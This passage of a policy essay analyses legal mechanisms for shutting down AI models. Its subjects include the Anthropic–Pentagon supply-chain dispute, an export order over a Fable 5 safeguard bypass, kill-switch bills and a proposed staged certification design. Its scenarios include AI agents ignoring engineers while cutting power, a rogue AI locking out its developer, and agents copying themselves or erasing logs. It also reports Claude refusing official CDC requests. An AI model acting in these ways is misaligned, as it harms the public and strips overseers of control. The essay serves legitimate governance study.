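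Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon's written explanation, a four-page memo, came three days later. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo and was also negotiating the contract, although a Pentagon regulation assigns the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

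The holder of a self-judging trigger can therefore gain without using the power, by threatening to use it unless a company gives way.

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252, passed in 2010, covers an "adversary" who might sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Under this law, the Secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, because it covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law, and can do so only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

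### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might refuse a lawful mission. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

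Government lawyers later focused on updates, arguing that a developer could hide a change in a new version that testing would miss, because nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model works. They also pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, but the episode shows that a developer's safeguards can obstruct official work without bad intent.

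Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepted that judges may review national-security decisions, but thought they should give more weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it does not justify barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorised that part of Hegseth's announcement.

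### What the two courts examined

Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March, 17 days after the company sued, but delayed her injunction for a week. She left the Pentagon free to drop Claude by ordinary means. If the Pentagon's concern was the chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026).

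The injunction helped Anthropic less than it seemed to. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought it did not affect the designation under the 2018 law. On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. It did not decide whether Hegseth had acted lawfully. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could never recover, but they gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

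Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had skipped steps that section 3252 requires. She read that law as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She also examined the alleged risk and found no stated basis for expecting sabotage.

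The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

| Question | Judge Lin, under the 2010 law | D.C. Circuit majority, under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| What was the motive? | To punish public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its speech |
| Did procedural errors matter? | Yes | No, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
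| What does the trigger cover? | Covert sabotage by an adversary | Manipulation by anyone, even with good intentions |
| Did the evidence show a risk? | No | Yes, there was "ample support" |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the wording does not explain the disagreement about motive, which concerned many of the same events. Lin was also reviewing the announcements with the most hostile language, in which Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs".

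The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the difficulty of inspecting AI models. At the hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges suggested that Claude's unpredictability and the Pentagon's lack of trust were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Her reasoning is better on this point, because if a model's opacity is enough to meet a trigger, every advanced model meets it, and whoever holds the power can use it against any developer.

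In its ruling on procedure, the majority reasoned that Anthropic's request for reconsideration, which Hegseth rejected on 3 June, made up for the missing notice in March. Under H.R. 9917, a company would also ask the same Secretary to reconsider, so a court could treat the Secretary's refusal as proof that the company had received a fair hearing.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that even the 2018 law required deception or subversion, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse expects it to grant the request because it has reversed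 rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

### Why the June order produced no ruling

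The Commerce Department's June order cut off many more users than the supply-chain designation did, but no court ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued but dropped the case when access returned.

The main reason is time. If Anthropic had sued on 12 June and a judge had worked at Lin's pace, an injunction would have come on 29 June and taken effect on 6 July. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, before the injunction would have taken effect. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to rule on Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. At that pace, it would have ruled on a 12 June request on 10 July.

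Anthropic also had more to gain from negotiating than from suing. Its models were offline worldwide, and the department it would have sued was the one that could restore them. After Fable 5 returned, a lawsuit could not have recovered the lost revenue, though it might have clarified the law. Lin pointed out that a government cannot always end a case by stopping the conduct being challenged, because the conduct might resume. But a company whose product is back on sale has little reason to spend years in litigation.

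The Export Control Reform Act would also have made a challenge harder. Lin tested Hegseth's reasons under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down decisions that the evidence does not support, but the export control law exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review. A challenger would have had to argue mainly that the order exceeded the department's powers or violated the Constitution.

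Retaliation would also have been harder to prove. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic in public posts, whereas Lutnick sent a private letter that mentioned military intelligence. Anthropic could have cited the earlier quarrel, but a judge would have needed the department's internal documents to tell whether that quarrel had influenced Lutnick.

### Secret evidence and conflicting tests

The government filed its entire record of the California designation in public, which made the supply-chain case unusually easy to examine and allowed Anthropic to correct a technical mistake. On 17 March, Michael told the court that the company's leaders might shut Claude off before or during a military operation. Anthropic explained that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. Michael's next declaration, a week later, no longer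 mentioned a shutdown during an operation, and the government never offered evidence that one was possible.

If Michael's claim had been in a secret file, the mistake might have gone uncorrected. American judges can read classified evidence in private, without the other side present. A judge can check that a document exists and supports what the government says, but may not notice that an engineer would find the claim absurd.

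Some procedures help a party respond to secret evidence. In *Al Haramain* (2012), a case about frozen assets, a federal appeals court held that the government should have considered giving the organisation an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with security clearance see the evidence. Britain uses "special advocates", lawyers who see secret material on a party's behalf but generally cannot discuss it with that party afterwards. That restriction would be especially harmful in an AI case, because the developer's engineers are often the ones who can explain what a test means. A closed hearing would work better if engineers with clearance could attend. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance when the Pentagon designated it.

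A judge who holds a closed hearing still has to resolve conflicts between tests. Lin could rule without a trial because the government did not contest Anthropic's account of its technology. In the Fable 5 dispute, however, officials and the company disagreed about how much the bypass unlocked. A judge could appoint an independent expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to try Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and on several weaker models. The results would show whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, but the law or the judge would still have to determine how much extra ability makes a risk "unacceptable".

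H.R. 9917 would make it harder for a court to use an expert, because it sends companies' challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. Appeals courts normally decide from the agency's written record and do not hear witnesses, while a trial judge can question engineers from both sides. If Congress wants judges to examine whether an AI incident occurred, it should let a trial court hear the case first.

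### Permission before an order

Under H.R. 9917, the government acts first and the company then petitions the D.C. Circuit. The bill provides no automatic stay, so the model would remain offline unless the judges suspended the order. The April ruling suggests they might refuse even if the company had a serious case. But a shutdown would also hurt hospitals and other customers, so judges might weigh the harms differently than they did for one military supplier.

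Anthropic has proposed the opposite sequence. On 16 October, Politico reported that the company had been showing members of Congress a confidential bill. Under the bill, a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon (chemical weapons are not listed), a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

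The rival FRONTIER Act sets almost the same threshold for an emergency, but lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model on his own written finding. The two proposals therefore differ mainly in who decides that an emergency exists.

Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop and was weaker than the main bill before Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). They also objected that outside evaluators would need no licence and that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected proposals it had made publicly since June. It admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but did not promise to change the requirement for a judge's approval.

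Court approval favours the developer when the evidence is unclear, as the advocates say. Under H.R. 9917, the company would have to show that the order was unlawful, while under Anthropic's draft the government would have to prove the danger. Officials who could not yet explain a model's behaviour might lose in court even if their fear was justified. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the change after two government actions against it within four months. Neely (2026) observes in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that companies tend to propose standards they can meet, and adds that the draft's full text is not public. But the arrangement the advocates prefer would leave the Secretary to decide whether the conditions for using his own power had been met, as in June.

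### How long each route takes

The table assumes that a company petitions the court on the day of an order and that the D.C. Circuit works as quickly as it did in the supply-chain case, which it had agreed to expedite. For Anthropic's draft bill, it assumes that an outside evaluator discovers the danger and takes the full 72 hours allowed to report it. It also assumes that a judge then takes three days to rule, as Judge Perry did over the Chicago deployment.

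| Time | Order first (H.R. 9917) | Permission first (Anthropic's draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The Secretary orders a shutdown, and the model goes offline | The evaluator finds an imminent risk, and the model stays online |
| Hour 48 | The company's time to ask the Secretary to reconsider runs out | The model is still online |
| Hour 72 | The model is still offline | The evaluator must have told the Commerce Department |
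| Day 6 | The model is still offline | The judge rules, and the model goes offline if the government has proved its case |
| Day 7 | The Secretary's silence counts as a refusal | – |
| Day 30 | The court decides whether to suspend the order | – |
| Day 200 | The court decides whether the order was lawful | – |

H.R. 9917 keeps a harmless model offline for about 30 days after a false alarm, or 200 if the court refuses to suspend the order. Anthropic's draft leaves a dangerous model running for six days when the alarm is real. Suppose a real emergency does harm d each day, a needless shutdown does harm c each day, and the alarm is real with probability p. If the judges reach the right answer, acting first, as H.R. 9917 does, causes less expected harm when 6pd > 30(1 − p)c, which is the same as d/c > 5(1 − p)/p.

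The emergency must therefore do more than five times as much daily damage as a needless shutdown if p is 0.50, and more than 20 times as much if p is 0.20. If a wrongly issued order lasts 200 days, those thresholds rise to about 33 and 133 times.

If AI agents are breaking into other companies' servers, the whole attack may last less than six days. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes after hearing only the government, but officials would still need to prepare an application while the attack continued. Letting the government act before a court rules is the better rule here, particularly if its order covers only the agents involved.

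The Fable 5 dispute is better suited to requiring a judge's permission before an order takes effect. Nobody had publicly identified damage in progress, and both sides could have described their tests to a judge within days. The government would have had to present Amazon's report and its own evaluation, and Anthropic could have answered them while its customers kept working. The delay could have been harmful if a hostile group was already using the bypass, as officials reportedly suspected, but the government could have presented that suspicion to a judge in a closed hearing.

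Someone must decide at the start whether a case is urgent, and an official who wants to avoid a judge has an incentive to call every case urgent. American surveillance law addresses this by letting the Attorney General approve emergency wiretaps of suspected foreign agents if the government applies to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence. An AI law could set a similar deadline for applying to a court after an emergency shutdown, but it would need a different penalty for falsely claiming urgency, because a shutdown produces no evidence to exclude.

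## The four mechanisms compared and combined

A law on AI shutdowns can use more than one mechanism, as the American rules on emergency wiretaps do. Automatic indicators, independent certification, dual-key triggers and judicial review fail in different circumstances, so one can sometimes work when another doesn't.

| Mechanism | Time to a first decision | More likely error | Who could capture it | Evidence it needs | If it fails |
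|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic indicator | Seconds to minutes | False alarms if emergencies are rare; misses if nobody foresaw the danger | Whoever takes the readings, usually the developer | One measurement and a fixed threshold | A harmless model stops, or a dangerous one keeps running |
| Independent certification | Hours if the certifier knows the model, otherwise weeks | Misses in ordinary times, false alarms after a disaster | Whoever appoints it, pays it or controls its access | Its own tests, or full access to other people's | No order can begin or continue |
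| Dual-key trigger | As long as the slower body takes | Misses | A party that controls both bodies | Separate evidence for each body | Deadlock, and the model keeps running |
| Judicial review | The holder decides at once; a court takes days to months | Misses, because there is no order to challenge | The holder, who writes the record | That record, plus an expert if tests conflict | A bad order stays in force until a ruling no longer matters |

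### Agents in a power network

Suppose a power company uses AI agents to balance its network. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the agents start opening circuit breakers and ignoring the engineers. About 300,000 households lose power immediately, and another 100,000 lose it every hour. The agents run on a commercial model that hospitals elsewhere also use.

An automatic indicator works best here, if someone has chosen the right one. A rule that cuts off any agent after it opens ten breakers without an engineer's approval would end the attack within minutes. A threshold based on harm would take far longer to trigger. If an outage costs $20 per household per hour, it would take nearly eight hours to cause $100 million in damage, the figure in the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917.

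Requiring certification before any order would take too long, even though experts could easily establish the facts from the company's logs. If they needed six hours to assemble and read the logs, 900,000 households would be without power by 8 a.m. A dual-key trigger that requires prior consent has the same weakness, because the second body might not answer until Monday.

Judicial review would not delay the minister, who could order a stop at 2.30 and defend it in court later. But it relies entirely on her being willing to act, because if she hesitates, the power company has no order to challenge.

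The order also has to reach someone who can carry it out. Perez lists six places where a person could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to other systems, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the electricity supply. Different firms usually control them. Stopping the model prevents new instructions, but the breakers may still respond to commands the agents have already sent.

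The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that attacks the electricity grid and changes the passwords on its own servers. An order to the locked-out developer would then achieve little. H.R. 9917 applies only to the company that operates the system and sells access to it. Perez would also let an agency give orders to hosting companies and suppliers of computing power, but only to avert serious and imminent harm.

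### A capability that the developer denies

Suppose an outside tester reports that a popular model can take over the controls of a water-treatment plant. The model succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts on a simulated plant, and nobody has been hurt. The developer repeats the test, gets 0 out of 20, and says the tester used settings that no customer can obtain. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the two teams probably tested under different conditions.

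An automatic indicator would not settle the dispute. A rule that stops any model with a success rate above 25% would stop this one if it used the tester's figure, but leave it running if it used the developer's. Drafters could specify the test conditions in advance, but they would have to guess which conditions people would later argue about.

A court that looks only for some factual basis would uphold a shutdown based on the tester's report. Judges who wanted to decide for themselves would need an expert to repeat the test, and the model might stay offline for weeks while they waited. A dual-key trigger shared by a minister and an evaluator would protect the developer from a minister looking for a pretext. But an evaluator who was unsure would block the order even if the tester was right.

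Certification suits this dispute best. An evaluator who already knew the model could repeat the 20 attempts with ordinary customer settings in a day or two, unless the developer refused access. If the model succeeded twice, she could certify that fact, but her expertise would not qualify her to decide whether a 10% success rate is acceptable, which is a judgment for someone who answers to voters.

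In the power network case, the facts are plain and delay causes the damage, whereas in the water-plant dispute the facts are unknown and waiting a few days would probably do little harm. A law that has to cover both cases needs someone who can act immediately and someone else with the time and skill to check.

### A staged design

The following design is an illustration. No legislature has adopted it, and other time limits could work.

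| Time | Who decides | What they decide | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 6 hours of an alarm | The holder | Whether to issue an order, with written reasons either way | The alarm lapses and no order begins |
| Up to hour 72 | The holder | A limited restriction on a named system | The order ends at hour 72 |
| By hour 72 | An independent certifier | Whether the facts stated in the order are true | The order lapses |
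| By day 14, then every 60 days | The legislature | Whether the order should continue | The order lapses |
| From the first day | A court, if anyone affected sues | Whether the order is lawful | The other deadlines still apply |

An alarm requires the holder to decide but does not stop anything itself, because most alarms are false when real emergencies are rare. The list of alarms would include a report from an accredited tester, so that the water-plant dispute qualifies. The holder could also act without an alarm, since nobody can list every danger in advance.

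Lapse is a weak default at this first stage, because a holder who wants to ignore a danger only has to wait six hours. The law should therefore send every expired alarm to the certifier and the legislature. They could not issue an order themselves, but they would know that the holder had failed to decide.

Seventy-two hours covers a weekend and gives an evaluator time to repeat a test. The holder would have to use the mildest measure likely to work. The U.S. bill H.R. 9917 lists useful options, including slowing a model down, disabling one capability, suspending particular accounts and moving users to an earlier version. In the power network, the minister could suspend the agents' accounts and leave the hospitals' access alone.

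The certifier would confirm only facts, such as whether the model took over the simulated plant under customer settings. The holder, and later the legislature, would judge whether those facts justify the restriction. The order ends if the certifier stays silent, which gives a minister a reason to help the certifier finish. If silence kept the order in force, she could keep a model offline by withholding evidence.

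The same reasoning applies to the legislature. Under the US National Emergencies Act, opponents of an emergency usually need two-thirds of both chambers to end it, whereas here its supporters would have to win a vote to keep it. The court is the exception. An order stays in force if the court doesn't rule, because otherwise a company could end any order by filing a challenge that no judge had time to hear.

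Under this timetable, the June order against Anthropic would have ended at 5.21 p.m. on Monday 15 June unless a body outside the Commerce Department had confirmed what Amazon's technique could do. Even with that confirmation, Congress would have had to vote by 26 June. The real order stayed in force for 18 days without either check.

### When lapse would be dangerous

Letting an unconfirmed order lapse is the better default only if the chance of a real emergency is low enough. If a real emergency does four times as much harm per day as a needless shutdown, as in the earlier examples, that chance must be below 20%. If it does forty times as much harm, the chance must be below about 2.4%, and a certifier's silence is rarely enough evidence that the chance is that low.

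The risk is greatest when the emergency itself causes the silence, for example if an attack on electricity and telephone networks stopped the certifier from reporting or the legislature from meeting. Lapse is also dangerous when a brief restart could do permanent damage, for instance if agents could use an hour online to copy themselves elsewhere or erase their logs. A hostile group that knew the deadline could wait for it to pass.

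Deputies in another city would reduce the first risk. The law could also allow one 72-hour extension if the certifier stated in writing that she could not finish and explained why. If she submitted nothing, the order would still end. Where the original fault remained, users could first return to an earlier version of the model.

Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to maintain minimum services, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments, during an AI interruption. A mistaken shutdown would then do less harm, so officials could justify a longer shutdown on weaker evidence.

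Some researchers would reverse the default, so that inaction stops the AI instead of ending the order. Perez describes proposals for AI chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. This guards well against missed emergencies, but a regulator could shut down a developer by not answering a renewal request, without making a determination that a court could examine. Perez accepts that the result depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence.

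### Ways round the deadlines

A minister could issue a 72-hour order, let it lapse, wait a day and issue another, keeping a model offline three days out of four. A limit on total uncertified time, such as six days for any one model in a 90-day period, would work better than requiring new evidence, which would not be enough because researchers regularly discover new ways round a model's safeguards. Once a model reached the limit, the certifier would have to confirm the facts before a new order began. The response to a third real emergency would then be slower, although the certifier should know the model well by then.

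Relabelling is harder to prevent. The deadlines bind only officials who use this law, and the Commerce Department could instead send another letter under the export rules. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that officials can use export controls and model reviews either for safety or to discipline a company that has displeased them.

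Congress could require any order making an AI system unavailable to follow the same deadlines, whichever statute the official cites. It tried something similar in 1978, when it made its surveillance procedures the exclusive means of wiretapping for foreign intelligence inside the United States. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush authorised wiretaps outside those procedures. His lawyers later argued that Congress had permitted them when it authorised military force. An exclusivity clause makes evasion easier to challenge in court, but a president can still cite another statute.

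Companies could also exploit a rule based on an order's effect. Anthropic could not apply the June order to foreigners alone, but another company might deliberately cut off all its customers so that a narrow export control would count as a shutdown and bring better legal protection. The certifier would have to check whether the company could have complied more narrowly.

Officials may not need an order. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request in June, under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary. Nobody can ban officials from asking, and in a real emergency a request may be the quickest way to stop a system. But the law could require them to publish any request to withhold a model, say within a week of making it.

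If an order lapses unless the certifier approves it, the minister has a reason to share evidence and the company has a reason to withhold it, because the minister loses her order and the company gets its model back when the certifier sees too little. If a company withholds data, the order should therefore continue until it complies, and a court should be available to decide whether the certifier asked for too much. H.R. 9917 would make a company preserve its model's weights and operating records, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security subpoena documents. The certifier needs that subpoena power herself, or the official who holds the override power will decide what she sees.

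She also needs sources that neither side controls, such as the electricity company's own breaker logs in the power network. Employees are another source. Perez notes that California and Connecticut now forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

Governments can also underfund a certifier. A minister who wanted to use the override power would be foolish to do this, because her orders would lapse without a certificate, but a government that preferred never to act would lose nothing by it. The Stimson Center reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million in 2027 from the cybersecurity agency whose director would carry out H.R. 9917. An understaffed agency is more likely to miss an emergency, even if the law sets deadlines.

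If a company took two days to comply with a 72-hour order, only one day of protection would remain. The 72 hours should therefore start when the company confirms that it has complied, a confirmation H.R. 9917 already requires. But the bill excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Ten 72-hour orders could expire in that time, so the excuse should not apply to emergency orders.

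### Gross's case for breaking the law openly

The staged design tries to fit emergencies into the law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross argued that officials should sometimes act outside the law. He thought governments facing a grave danger will do whatever they consider necessary, and that constitutional arguments have rarely stopped them. If the law bends to permit this, the exception tends to remain after the danger has passed. He therefore wanted to keep the ordinary rules strict. In an extreme case an official could break them, provided she then admitted it and asked the public to approve.

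An official who breaks the law risks prosecution, a lawsuit or the loss of her job until the public approves of what she did. Legislators can protect her by passing an indemnity act, and voters can re-elect the politician responsible. Gross separates what an official should do from whether it was wrong. Breaking the law may be the best available choice and still be a wrong she has to answer for.

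His clearest example is George Little, an American naval captain during the undeclared war with France at the end of the eighteenth century. Congress had authorised the navy to seize certain ships sailing to French ports, but President Adams's instructions also covered ships coming from them. Little captured a Danish ship, the *Flying Fish*, on its way from a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court made him pay damages, because a president's order could not legalise what Congress had not allowed. Congress reimbursed him in 1807, though the seizure remained illegal.

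Applied to AI, this approach would leave no standing override power for a minister to abuse. During the attack on the power network, she would demand a shutdown without legal authority, publish what she had done and ask for approval. Relabelling would be pointless, since she would have to admit that no statute covered her. Courts could interpret the law strictly without fearing that this would leave the country defenceless. The personal risk would discourage a minister who wanted power, but it would also make a fair-minded one hesitate.

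The main objection is that people who already control the government can easily win approval. Gross concedes that his model sets no limit on what the public may approve. He also acknowledges that the American government now pays damages for its officials almost automatically, which weakens the deterrent. Gross includes pardons as a route to forgiveness, but an American president can pardon the officials who carried out his own illegal order, and he would then be judging his own emergency both before and after the event.

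Germany is the extreme example. In July 1934, Hitler's cabinet passed a law declaring that the killings of his rivals over the previous days had been lawful self-defence by the state. Carl Schmitt published an article defending the killings. Gross answers such cases by arguing that no constitution can save a people who no longer care about liberty. That may be true of Germany in 1934, but approval can also come too easily in a healthy democracy. In a September 2026 poll that Frazier and Klaassen cite, half of American adults wanted AI development paused. A president who illegally shut down an unpopular AI company would start with a sympathetic public, even if the evidence was weak and secret.

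Little also had a practical advantage over the minister, because he commanded a warship and she needs a company to obey her. A developer that complies with an unlawful demand may be sued by its customers, and one that asks its lawyers first may act too late. Gross wrote mainly about violent crises, in which soldiers and police can act directly. Stopping an AI system usually depends on private firms, which have more reason to cooperate quickly when an order is lawful.

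His insistence on openness is still worth adopting. The law could require the holder to sign each order personally and publish her reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Under his model, if a plainly dangerous system were about to go back online because of the legal deadlines, a responsible official could also keep it off, admit that she was breaking the law and accept the consequences.

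### Other proposals for AI shutdowns

Of the recent writers on shutdown authority, Perez comes closest to the staged design. He proposes short orders that an agency can renew only by showing again that they are necessary, but he does not specify who must accept that showing. If the agency itself does, the trigger remains self-judging at every renewal. Requiring a separate certifier would fix this, but an order could then lapse by mistake.

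Perez also wants the firms involved to agree on a shutdown plan before they deploy an AI agent, and to check that any command to stop it comes from someone with authority. Both ideas would improve the staged design, which assigns the decision but does not ensure that anyone can carry it out. They matter most in cases like the power network, where several firms may have to act together within minutes.

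Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make a much larger proposal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments would use it once they had the political will, and the halt might last for decades. They list a suitable emergency response plan among their open research questions. A 72-hour order could form part of such a plan, but a halt lasting decades would need a treaty and ordinary legislation, and should not be built out of renewed emergency orders.

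Other writers doubt that shutdown powers are worth having. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The piece argues that attackers could exploit a compulsory off switch, that foreign governments would avoid American AI, and that the bill gives officials too much discretion over what counts as a risk.

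The point about discretion is sound, and independent certification is one answer to it. The comparison with the 1993 chip is weaker, because developers can already switch off models that run on their own servers, as Anthropic did within hours in June. Requiring them to keep that ability adds less new danger than building a hidden way into every telephone. An off switch built into AI chips would be closer to the 1993 case.

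The Stimson Center would put most of the effort into repairing software and strengthening infrastructure, because restrictions gain little time. It cites an estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. This is a good argument against a long order in the water-plant dispute, where the plant's owners could use a short restriction to fix their controls before a similar model became available to everyone. The argument is less helpful once agents are opening breakers. Stronger infrastructure would limit the damage, but someone would still have to decide whether to stop the agents.
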